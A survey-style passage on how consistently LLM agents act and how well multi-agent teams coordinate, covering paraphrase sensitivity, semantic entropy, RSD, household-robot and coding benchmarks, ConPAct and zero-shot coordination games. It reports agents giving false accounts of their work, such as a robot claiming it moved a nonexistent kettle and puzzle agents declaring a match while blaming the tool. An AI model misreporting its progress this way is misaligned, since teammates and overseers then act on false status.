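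Models often answer at least one wording of a question correctly, so Faghih and colleagues had them paraphrase each question themselves before answering it. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but for five of those six it raised the share of wrong answers far more. Qwen3 8B went from 2.7% to 4.0% correct and from 48.3% to 76.3% wrong, because it abstained less often. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with 2.4 points more correct answers and only 0.2 points more wrong ones. For most of these models, the technique seems to encourage guessing more than it recovers knowledge, so a teammate would be worse off if the model used it.

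### When the surrounding text changes

Even an irrelevant sentence can change a model's answer. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, the model might read that an ancient castle had many tourists that weekend. They sampled 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and scored how similar the two sets were from 0 to 1, where 1 means no shift.

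Answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. Wu and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Averaged over 16 models, their score had an AUROC of 0.917 on arithmetic word problems, against 0.861 for rerunning the same prompt and checking agreement. On high-school statistics questions, the figures were only 0.597 and 0.577. Asking a model how confident it was gave between 0.49 and 0.54 on all six benchmarks, which is close to chance. In a comparison of 26 models on the statistics questions, newer models' answers shifted less.

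This suggests that rerunning an agent on its own context underestimates how differently a teammate might respond. The database agent could interpret "clean up" the same way ten times in a row, but interpret it differently once a page of the storage agent's logs is added to its context.

### Agents that repeat a task

Each step an agent takes changes what it reads at the next. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for a document, retrieve it or finish with an answer. The average number of different action sequences in ten runs on the same question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

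The agents were much more accurate on questions they approached consistently. When the ten runs on a question used at most two different sequences, accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model. When they used four or more, it was 41% to 65%. Much of this gap reflects difficulty, since hard questions cause both more errors and more varied sequences. Among easy questions, the gap shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro and disappeared for Claude. After a statistical adjustment for difficulty, consistency was still linked to accuracy in three of the four models, strongly for Gemini and weakly for GPT-5 and Llama.

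So disagreement between runs is a warning sign of errors, though it doesn't prove that inconsistency causes them. On a subset of the questions, disagreement predicted failure better than the models' stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 across three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked whether agents vary in which tools they call or in the arguments they pass. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each performed 19 office tasks ten times. The simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email search, always returned the same output for the same input.

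Yagubyan counts how many tool names one must insert, delete or replace to turn one run's tool sequence into another's. Dividing that count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity. If one run of the storage agent checks the disk, makes a backup and reports, and another skips the backup, one change in three steps gives a similarity of 0.67. The score for arguments is the number of settings two calls share divided by the number of distinct settings across both. If both calls back up the same table but save it to different folders, they share one of three distinct settings (the table and two folders), which gives 0.33.

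The average scores were 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments. Agents seem more consistent in their choice of tools than of arguments, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. A single changed argument lowers the score sharply, as the folder example shows. If two runs call different tools at the same step, the argument score for that step is also zero.

Models completed 90.2% of runs correctly when their choice of tools was consistent and 61.2% when it was not, but the argument score did not predict success. Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. The argument result may not carry over to teams. An agent that saves a backup to an unusual folder can find it again, but a teammate that looks in the usual folder will conclude that no backup exists.

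Agents were less consistent when requests were vague. On tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the tool score fell from 0.89 to 0.79 and the argument score from 0.72 to 0.52. The drop in the argument score was larger than any reliable difference between models, so a company might gain more by making its requests specific than by buying a better model. Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps. However, even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so most divergences had to come early, and the finding is weak support for monitoring those steps in particular.

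### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Comparing text word for word would exaggerate inconsistency. In Yagubyan's experiment, fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly, even though the agents had often done the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares meanings instead. It works in three steps. The evaluator samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups. Two answers typically belong together if each implies the other. If a share p(c) of the answers falls in group c, then

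semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose the evaluator asks the database agent ten times what it will do. If all ten answers amount to "empty the tables", the only group has a share of 1 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, however differently the agent phrases them. If five mean "empty the tables", three "repair the rows" and two "delete the old files", the entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

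(A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.) Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

A high value doesn't always indicate a mistake, since the company would accept either emptying or repairing. A value of zero isn't conclusive either, because an agent that picks its usual reading 90% of the time will give only that reading in about 35% of ten-answer samples (0.9^10).

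Semantic entropy also covers only one answer at a time, whereas agents can agree on the first step and part ways later. Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD), the measure that Abichandani and colleagues propose, adds up the disagreement over a whole run. It starts two independent runs from the same point s and compares their actions at each step t. The distance d is 0 if the actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight:

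RSD(s) = E[Σ_t γ^t · d(a_t, a′_t)]

where a_t and a′_t are the two runs' actions and E is the average over many pairs of runs. Take γ = 0.9, and suppose both runs begin by listing the tables (0), then make queries whose relation is unclear (0.5), and then one empties a table while the other repairs it (1). If they agree or stop after that, the pair's total is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.26.

If RSD is below 0.25 and the model comparing the actions classifies them correctly, at least 1 − 2 × RSD of the agent's probability at that point lies on a single group of equivalent actions. For example, at an RSD of 0.1, the agent will take its usual action, in one phrasing or another, at least 80% of the time.

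Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network to predict RSD from the conversation so far, which gives a score before the agent acts. They then used the prediction as a reward to make agents more consistent. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, measured RSD fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox, a tool-use benchmark, but hardly changed on τ²-bench, which simulates airline customer service (0.873 to 0.875). These figures are rough because the tests used only eight tasks per benchmark. On one τ²-bench task, the model's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 while its results became less spread out, which shows that rewarding consistency alone can make a model fail more consistently.

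### Errors that a model repeats

An agent that always fails in the same way has an RSD of zero, and semantic entropy doesn't detect this kind of failure either. If the storage agent misreads the same log line every time, ten runs will produce ten false reports that the backup finished. The entropy will be zero, as it would be if the reports were true.

Such errors are common enough to matter. In Mehta's experiment, between 5.5% and 10% of questions had a consistent approach and a wrong majority answer, depending on the model. GPT-5 was right 79.6% of the time on a single run. If it had the same chance on every question, with independent runs, then answers on which three runs agreed would be right at least 98% of the time. In fact they were right 88.1% of the time. A majority vote of three should similarly have raised accuracy to about 89%, and it reached 80.1%. (The scoring exaggerates this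 a little, because it marked some correct answers wrong for small differences in wording, such as "and" for "&".)

Agreement between runs still works as a filter. For three of the four models, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised accuracy by barely one point.

Comparing repeated runs may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions it approached consistently, compared with 25% for Llama, and disagreement between runs predicted failure least well for Claude. A more consistent model makes fewer errors that reruns can expose, so a larger share of its remaining errors has to be caught by checking the logs or other outside evidence.

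### From one agent to several

Two agents that each choose their usual reading of "clean up" 90% of the time, independently of each other, agree only 82% of the time. Larger teams do worse. If p is each agent's chance of choosing "empty the tables" over "repair the rows", all n agents agree with probability

p^n + (1 − p)^n

For five agents at p = 0.9 that is about 59%.

| Number of agents | All agree if p = 0.9 | All agree if p = 0.99 |
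|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 98% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

Consistency that seems good in one agent can be poor in a team. For five agents to agree 95% of the time, each must choose the usual reading about 99% of the time.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, which was true in Mehta's experiment because every run started afresh and no run could change the documents that the others searched. Agents on a team rarely work under those conditions. If the database agent has already emptied one table, the storage agent will see it empty and may conclude that this is what "clean up" means. An agent that reads another agent's plan before making its own may follow it. Both effects make agreement more likely, whether or not the first agent was right.

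Shared training can have a similar effect. A model that chooses the intended reading 90% of the time overall might do so in nine out of ten runs on every instruction. Or it might always choose it on nine instructions out of ten and never on the tenth. In the first case two copies agree 82% of the time. In the second they always agree, and on every tenth instruction they are wrong together. One can describe the range in between with a correlation ρ between the two agents' readings, which raises their chance of agreeing to

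p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 this equals 0.82 + 0.18ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 91% agreement. The clustered errors in *Humanity's First Exam* and the repeated errors in Mehta's runs suggest that the correlation between copies of one model is well above 0 and well below 1. Copies will disagree less often than the simple formula predicts, but they are also worse at catching each other's mistakes.

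Different contexts can make two agents disagree with each other even when each is consistent with itself. Suppose the database agent's instructions are full of commands for emptying tables, so it reads "clean up" as "empty" 95% of the time. The storage agent has just read a guide to repairing data and chooses "empty" only 5% of the time. Two runs of either agent would agree about 90% of the time, so each would look reliable when tested alone. But the two agents would agree with each other only 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. Rerunning each agent separately would not reveal the conflict, but asking both what they are about to do would reveal it about 90% of the time. Agents built on different models can have conflicting conventions even when they read the same text.

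## Does talking align what agents believe about the world?

Agents can tell each other what they have seen and what they are about to do. In theory, if messages are free and truthful, this lets a team plan as well as a single agent that sees everything. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested whether LLM agents get this benefit, using two simulated household robots that saw different parts of a house. Messages almost eliminated duplicated actions, but pairs that talked completed fewer tasks than silent pairs.

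### Household robots that can talk

The tasks come from PARTNR, a benchmark of household chores in simulated homes. A four-legged robot and a humanoid start in different rooms, and a separate LLM planner controls each. Both can search rooms and carry objects, but only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on. Each agent keeps a private list of the rooms, furniture and objects it has come across. The simulator carries out every movement without error, so failures come from the agents' decisions.

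Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared three arrangements. In the first, agents could not send messages. In the second, an agent that wrote to its partner gave up its turn to act. In the third, an agent could attach a message to any action. They also tested versions of the second and third arrangements in which the prompt encouraged agents to talk more.

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Success rate | Share of requirements met | Conflict rate | Messages per run |
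|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Costed messages | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| Costed, encouraged | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.000 | 4.2 |
| Free messages | 0.412 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 19.2 |

A run succeeds only if the agents meet every requirement of the task. The conflict rate is how often the agents choose the same action on the same target when both are choosing a new action. Silent agents did this 94% of the time and still completed 71% of their tasks, so most of the duplication wasted effort without making the task fail.

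Costed messages nearly ended the duplication, but success fell by 18 percentage points. The cost of talking doesn't explain the drop, because success was even lower when messages were free. The other two models showed the same pattern with costed messages. Conflict fell by 60 points and success by 37 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while conflict fell by 41 points and success by 5 for Mistral Large.

With costed messages, Sonnet's share of requirements met fell by only 4 points, much less than its success rate, so the pairs that talked must often have done most of a task but left something out. This fits a pattern in the logs, where one agent reported that a phase was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped too early. Silent pairs kept working on the same tasks and finished them.

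The size of the drop is uncertain. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say that the table covers 80 runs per condition, but 80 runs can't give a success rate of 0.706 (56 successes would be 0.700 and 57 would be 0.7125). All five success rates are consistent with 51 runs per condition, which would mean that silent pairs succeeded 36 times and pairs with costed messages 27 times.

### Measuring whether beliefs converge

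To find out why talking hurt, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured how much the two agents' pictures of the house overlapped. If V₁ and V₂ are the sets of things each agent has seen, then

observation convergence = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

Observation convergence is the number of things both agents have seen, divided by the number that at least one has seen. Belief convergence applies the same formula to two other sets, B₁ and B₂. Each contains everything one agent has seen plus everything its partner has mentioned to it. The alignment gap is belief convergence minus observation convergence, and it measures what the messages add.

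Suppose one agent has seen {a, b, c, d} and the other {c, d, e, f}. They share two of six objects, so observation convergence is 0.33. If the first agent tells the second about a, the second agent's beliefs become {a, c, d, e, f}. The sets now share three of six objects, so belief convergence is 0.50 and the gap is +0.17. If the first agent also mentions four objects it has invented, the second agent adds them to its beliefs. The sets then share three of ten objects, belief convergence falls to 0.30, and the gap is −0.03.

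Something like this happened to the robots. With costed messages, the alignment gap at the end of a run was −0.15. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür left out everything that neither agent had seen, the gap became +0.19. Such things made up 60% to 69% of all mentions, depending on the condition. The full breakdown for costed messages was:

| Who had seen the thing mentioned | Share of 511 mentions |
|---|---|
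| Neither agent | 66% |
| Both agents | 22% |
| Only the sender | 12% |
| Only the receiver | 1% |

Only about one in nine mentions referred to something that the sender alone had seen. This share was lower than it would have been if agents had named things at random from their own lists, by 8.5 percentage points when messages carried a cost and by 23.2 points when they were free. When messages were free, agents also repeatedly sent nearly identical status updates.

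Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that supported messages align the agents' beliefs and that hallucinated references cancel the gain. With costed messages, belief convergence was 0.51, and it would have been about 0.86 without the mentions of unseen things. But overlap isn't a goal in itself. Silent pairs ended with the highest overlap, 0.92, apparently because both agents searched the same places. Two agents that divided the house efficiently would have little overlap in what they had seen and might not need much more.

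### A run that messages helped and one they ruined

Two runs show details that the averages leave out. In the first, with costed messages, the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The robot proposed to place the pineapple first and asked the humanoid to wait for its report. The humanoid restated what it would wait for, which is good evidence that it had understood. The robot then named the counter where it had put the pineapple and gave the exact action for placing the food beside it. The pair met every requirement, while the silent pair met a third of them on the same task.

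In the second run, with free messages, the agents had to carry an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put them all on a dining-room chair. At the first step, the robot falsely reported that it had moved the kettle, while the humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle. One step later, the humanoid confirmed that the kettle had been moved, but the robot now said that it couldn't find it. The humanoid "corrected" the robot, which accepted the correction. They later gave up on the lamp and the backpack and reported putting the kettle on a chair. The pair met none of the requirements, while the silent pair met 83%.

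(According to Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, the simulator contained no electric kettle at any point in this run. That is hard to reconcile with the silent pair's 83%, so the kettle may have had another name.)

Both agents had evidence against the false report, since each had looked for the kettle and failed to find it. The robot contradicted its own claim, but its partner had already accepted the claim and convinced the robot that it was true. The storage agent's false "backup finished" report could persist in the same way, even if the agent later noticed that the backup was missing.

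### Did hallucinated objects cause the failures?

The kettle run shows that one false report can ruin a task. It is harder to show that hallucinated objects caused the general drop in success, because the count of unseen objects combines several things.

Agents can mention an object that neither has seen without making it up. The formal definition of a mention covers only things that exist in the house, so a made-up object shouldn't count. Many of the unseen objects may be ones that the task names and the agents have yet to find. If the lamp is unseen, the count doesn't distinguish "I will look for the lamp in the bedroom," which is a plan, from "The lamp is in the bedroom," which is a hallucination if no one has looked.

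The count also seems to miss some things the agents had seen. In the pineapple run, one of the robot's reports mentioned the pineapple, the counter where the robot had put it, the kitchen and the toy food. The analysis lists two of these four as unseen by either agent, but the robot must have seen at least three to do what it reported. A possible reason is that the analysis relies on the last saved copy of each agent's list, which may be out of date.

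Other errors go the opposite way, because the software recognises only simulator labels such as "toy_food_1" and misses phrases like "the lamp". An LLM judge that read 60 of the messages found three times as many mentions as the software did and classed 82% of them as unseen, compared with 67% for the software. But phrases like "the lamp" often repeat the wording of the task, so many of these extra mentions may be plans too.

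The alignment gap is hard to interpret because an invented object enters the receiver's beliefs but not those of the agent that mentioned it. In the worked example, four inventions therefore lowered belief convergence from 0.50 to 0.30. If the sender also counted as believing what it had said, the two agents would share seven of ten things, and belief convergence would rise to 0.70. The kettle run looks more like this second case, because both agents came to treat the same false event as settled. Talking may therefore have brought the agents' beliefs together on things that were false or unchecked, and the figure of −0.15 doesn't show that it drove them apart.

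The change from −0.15 to +0.19 comes from recalculating the metric. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür didn't rerun the tasks with only supported messages, so they didn't measure whether success would recover. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that test, with newer models and 1,000 PARTNR tasks. Whenever its two agents were in the same room, the software merged their knowledge of objects without errors. The agents couldn't send messages.

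| | Success without sharing | Success with error-free sharing | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4% | 79.9% | −25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3% | 82.2% | −23% |

Sharing accurate knowledge made these agents faster but no more successful. If the same is true of the older models, removing false claims from their messages would eliminate a source of harm but wouldn't by itself make them succeed more often than they do without talking. Any further gain would have to come from plans and requests, like those in the pineapple run, which the shared knowledge didn't include.

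Even accurate information can lower success. For the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, error-free sharing alone reduced success from 60.9% to 54.3%. When its agents could also see what their partner was doing, success was 62.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that objects appeared in the agent's list without any indication of who had found or moved them, so the agent couldn't tell which jobs its partner was already doing.

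In the same study, asking each agent to predict its partner's next action also lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by up to 7.1 points. An agent that expects its partner to fetch a cup may leave the cup alone, and if the prediction is wrong, no one fetches it. Mentions of unseen objects in the robots' messages could therefore have lowered success even where they were plans and not hallucinations.

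### What newer models gain from talking

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models sometimes do benefit from messages. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in another household simulator. Removing communication consistently lowered performance, most of all when each agent had to stay in its own rooms and hand objects over to the other. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) found that communication also helped in a survival game, contributing more to coordination than memory or reasoning did.

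The task may explain why the results differ from the earlier study's. Agents confined to separate rooms can't reliably hand objects over without telling each other where the objects are. In PARTNR, an agent can often find an object by searching, so messages help it less, but false ones can do just as much harm.

The content of the messages also seems to matter. In *MECoBench*, runs in which one agent asked the other for a concrete action, such as picking up an object, had success rates 12 to 13 points higher than runs without such requests. When agents reported newly found objects, success rates were 5 points higher if they could move freely, but 7 points lower if they had to stay in their rooms. These are correlations, and task difficulty could account for some of them. For instance, runs in which agents asked for each other's location did worse, probably because agents ask more when they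 are already doing badly.

The results in programming look more like those of the household robots. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents added different features to the same program. Letting GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents exchange messages significantly reduced clashes between their edits but didn't raise their success rate. The agents could agree on who would change which lines without agreeing on what the code should do.

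Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In their harder tasks, two requests called for conflicting changes to the same code, though it was possible to satisfy both.

| Who did the work | Both requests satisfied |
|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% |
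| Two agents that could send messages | 20% to 32%, depending on the set-up |
| Two agents that could send messages and also had each other's request | 56% |

Success rose most in the last row, where the researchers supplied the text of the agents' requests. The agents could have copied this text into their messages at any time, so the result suggests that the channel could carry what they needed and that they used it poorly. But the researchers also told these agents to solve both problems together, which may account for some of the improvement.

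What the agents have to describe also matters. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the information for a joint decision between two or three agents and compared their result with that of a single agent that had all the information. A score of 100 represents the best possible decision.

| GPT-5.1 | Agents that talk | One agent with all the information |
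|---|---|---|
| Choosing a menu from numerical data | 96 | 97 |
| Choosing a menu from partly verbal descriptions | 56 | 91 |
| Dividing tasks among a team | 80 | 92 |

The pair lost almost nothing when it had numbers to exchange. With verbal descriptions, 40% of its menus were impossible, for example because the kitchen lacked the ingredients, and scored zero. The rest averaged about 93 (56/0.6), so impossible menus account for the whole loss. Talking can also help, because it gives agents a chance to catch mistakes. Teams of GPT-4.1-mini agents scored 50 on dividing tasks, while a single agent with all the information scored 41. The models ran with their internal reasoning switched off, so these scores may understate what they can do.

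Longer messages don't necessarily help. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% of mazes when it had the whole maze. Agents that had to work together by exchanging unrestricted text almost never succeeded, and exchanging probabilities could work better.

### How conversations break down

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four puzzles that neither agent could solve alone, then recorded and examined 100 conversations for each puzzle. The pairs succeeded 60.5% of the time. The researchers then added "repair instructions" to both agents' prompts and ran 50 more conversations per puzzle.

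| Puzzle | How the agents depend on each other | Success | Success with repair instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract figures | One sees four figures in order, and the other has to pick them out | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the map, and the other has to move through it | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | 80% |
| Scenes | Each sees a version of a picture with different objects missing | 80% | 88% |
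| All four | | 60.5% | 70.5% |

Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list the errors in every conversation, including the successful ones. They then grouped the 1,621 errors by the similarity of their descriptions.

| Type of error | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Visual interpretation | Misreading the symbols in a grid | 6% |
| Spatial reasoning | Sending the partner into an obstacle that is on the map | 6% |
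| Progress tracking | Repeating a move that has already failed | 15% |
| Feedback integration | Submitting the same rejected answer again | 21% |
| Verification | Declaring the task complete without a proper check | 35% |
| Grounding | Describing an object too vaguely to identify | 17% |

Poor use of feedback separated failed conversations from successful ones most clearly, appearing in 78.5% of the failures and 21.5% of the successes. Verification errors were more common in successful conversations (89% against 70%), perhaps because those pairs checked more often and so had more chances to make a mistake.

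One of the grid conversations shows how agreement can hide an error. A tool that compared the agents' grid with the target reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed the discrepancy on an error in the tool. Only the tool's report showed that they were wrong. They had the same view of the grid and reached the same conclusion, so they would have scored perfectly on a measure of alignment.

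The repair instructions target errors like this. They include treating a first interpretation as a hypothesis, trusting tool results over intuition, never resubmitting a rejected answer, and changing strategy after two failures. The overall gain of 10 points is statistically significant (p = 0.019), though none of the gains on individual puzzles is. Hernandez and Wilson didn't test the instructions separately, so it's unclear which ones helped.

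The taxonomy is a useful checklist, but the percentages make its categories look firmer than they are. The method split the errors into three groups and each group into two, so it would have produced six types whatever the data. GPT-4o also judged its own conversations, and the mix of errors may differ in other models.

The low score on abstract figures is probably out of date. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5 agents identified such figures in 95% of rounds, close to the 99.8% that human pairs achieved. The task in that study was somewhat different: the describer had to single out one figure on a board of 20 pieces, and the partner could ask questions.

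But the GPT-5 pairs succeeded without ever developing the kind of shorthand that people use. A human pair might begin with a long description of an orange dinosaur and end up saying "the dinosaur". The GPT-5 pairs used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for people.

To test whether the shared wording depended on the partner, the researchers compared rounds from different pairs that had described the same figure. Human wording overlapped less between strangers than between partners. For GPT-5, the overlap was about the same in both cases, so the agents seem to have used the same words because they would describe the figure that way to anyone. Such shared defaults work well when both agents are copies of one model and see the same picture, but they don't show that either agent has learned what its partner understands.

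### Making agents state what they see

Even copies of one model that look at the same picture can disagree about what it shows. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents in which a planner sets the next goal and an actor carries it out. One of the tests was Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes into place. In one case, the actor was trying to do what the planner wanted but read a box as being one column too far to the right. It pushed right twice, instead of right and then up, and the box got stuck.

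To detect such disagreements, the researchers had both agents fill in the same short form before either saw the other's answers. Each field has a fixed list of possible values, so a simple program can compare the forms and count any difference as a mismatch. For the staging task, a form might have one field for whether the backup has finished, failed or not been checked, and another for whether "clean up" means emptying or repairing the tables. The comparison doesn't require a judge or access to the true state of the world.

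Mismatches were common at the points where the planner and actor handed over to each other:

| Two copies of | Mismatch with screenshots | Mismatch with text descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.6% | 2.5% |

Much of the problem therefore comes from reading images, but some of it remains when the input is text. Random variation doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because giving two copies of a model different roles is enough to make them read the same scene differently. Li and colleagues ran the planner and the actor repeatedly on 300 fixed screenshots. For all eight models, the two roles disagreed with each other more often than each disagreed with itself, by 22.8 points for Claude Opus 5.

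Of the failed runs analysed, 85% contained at least one mismatch, but this is weak evidence that mismatches cause failure. If each handover independently has a 30% chance of containing a mismatch, about 88% of runs with six handovers will contain at least one (1 − 0.7⁶), whether they succeed or fail.

The experiments that supplied extra information are better evidence. When the planner set an impossible goal, a GPT-5.6-sol actor correctly handed control back 0.4% of the time. Given the relevant facts about the scene, it did so 94.5% of the time, while random values in the same format made no difference. In another test, a GPT-5.6-sol planner and its actor, the related model GPT-5.6-terra, received the true state of the game. Mismatches fell from 61.9% to 7.3%, and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. The added information corrected the agents' errors as well as their disagreements, so this test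 doesn't show how much agreement alone helps.

In the proposed method, ConPAct, the harness pauses the task when two forms conflict and shows both agents the disputed fields. It can't supply the correct answers. The agents look again, discuss those fields and refill the form, repeating this until the forms match or the discussion reaches its limit. Unlike a general debate, the discussion covers only the facts that the agents have read differently.

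With the same GPT-5.6 pair, this method raised the success rate on MiniGrid, a set of grid-world puzzles, from 38.6% to 54.4%. On Sokoban, the gains ranged from 3.7 to 11.5 points across four pairs of models. On 361 ordinary desktop tasks, the method beat the better of two simpler methods by only about one point, so the large gains may depend on puzzles in which misreading one position causes failure.

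Resolving disagreements works much better when both agents take part. On Sokoban, the GPT-5.6 pair resolved 98.0% of its disagreements when both agents could revise their forms and knew which fields conflicted. It resolved 90.8% when both could revise but didn't know which fields conflicted, and 37.7% when only the actor could revise. The method also did better than asking the models to try again, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

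Li and colleagues also trained smaller models on examples of agents resolving their disagreements. A pair of Qwen3-VL-32B models reached 39.7% on MiniGrid, compared with 29.1% for the best alternative training method. With a related form of training, the models' readings of Sokoban became more accurate even before any discussion.

Comparing forms can't catch an error that both agents make, as when both robots believed they had moved the kettle. It also works only when both agents can observe the same fact. The database agent can't see the backups, so it would have to mark that field "not checked", and the comparison would miss the storage agent's false "finished".

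## Do separately built agents give a signal the same meaning?

ConPAct's forms work because both agents start with the same fields and the same lists of values. Agents from different developers may share neither. If one company built the storage agent and another built the database agent, the two may interpret the mark "clean" differently, even if each company tested its own agent carefully.

### Zero-shot coordination

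Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. Agents built by different people have to work together the first time they meet. Their developers may agree on general principles beforehand, but not on anything specific to the task.

Two scores show how well an agent copes. In self-play, the tester pairs the agent with a copy of itself. In cross-play, the tester pairs it with an agent that someone else built. Because the two roles in a task may differ, the cross-play score of agents i and j averages both arrangements:

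cross-play(i, j) = ½ [J(i in role 1, j in role 2) + J(j in role 1, i in role 2)]

where J is the team's average reward. An agent with a high self-play score and a low cross-play score probably relies on a private convention, which works only with partners that happen to share it.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested LLM agents on small games, each built around one kind of coordination problem. They explained cross-play in the prompts and asked the agents to aim for a high cross-play score, thereby warning them that their partner might reason differently.

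### The Cat and Dog game

The simplest of the games has two players, Alice and Bob, with a wall between them. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Bob then guesses the animal or declines to guess. Alice can also end the game at once for 1 point. The players share all rewards.

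| What Alice does | What Bob does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Nothing | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Uses the light | Guesses right | 10 |
| Uses the light | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Uses the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

Two conventions would earn the full 10 points: "on" can mean cat or it can mean dog. Neither is better than the other, and the players can't discuss it. Suppose Bob always guesses and shares Alice's convention with probability q. Signalling then earns, on average,

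10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Signalling earns more on average than the certain 5 points only if q is above 0.75. If nothing favours either convention, q is 0.5 and signalling earns 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

Bob's threshold is lower. Once Alice has signalled, guessing beats the 0.5 points for declining whenever q is above 0.525. At q = 0.6, Bob should therefore guess even though Alice should not have signalled.

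Pairs that always signal may average less than 5 points even when most agents share a convention. If 80% of agents used one convention and 20% used the other, two agents drawn at random would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and pairs that always signalled would average 3.6 points.

In the staging task, removing the wall corresponds to sending the database agent the backup log. The log takes longer to read than the word "clean", but the database agent doesn't have to guess what it means.

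### Two conventions that both seemed natural

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points, but it chose to try for 10. It used "on" for cat, reasoning that an action usually stands for the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, called "on" for dog the natural convention, and guessed dog, so the team lost 10 points.

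Gemini 3 Pro used the same convention every time, so it did well with copies of itself. Several other models had no stable convention. When Hayler and colleagues ran each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. In self-play, Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 53% of games and averaged −0.75 points, about what blind guessing would earn. This may be because the model justifies "on" afresh each time as the obvious sign for whatever animal it sees.

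Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played correctly. They removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob if they saw only a light. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of runs.

Hayler and colleagues then changed the game's description but not its rewards, so a player that reasoned only from the rewards would have made the same choices.

- When the signals became a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think did so less often.
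- A German description made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game for 1 point.
- When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy of the same model, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of runs and otherwise turned the light on for either animal. The two small models' rate of removing the wall fell from over 95% to about 50% when they saw a dog.

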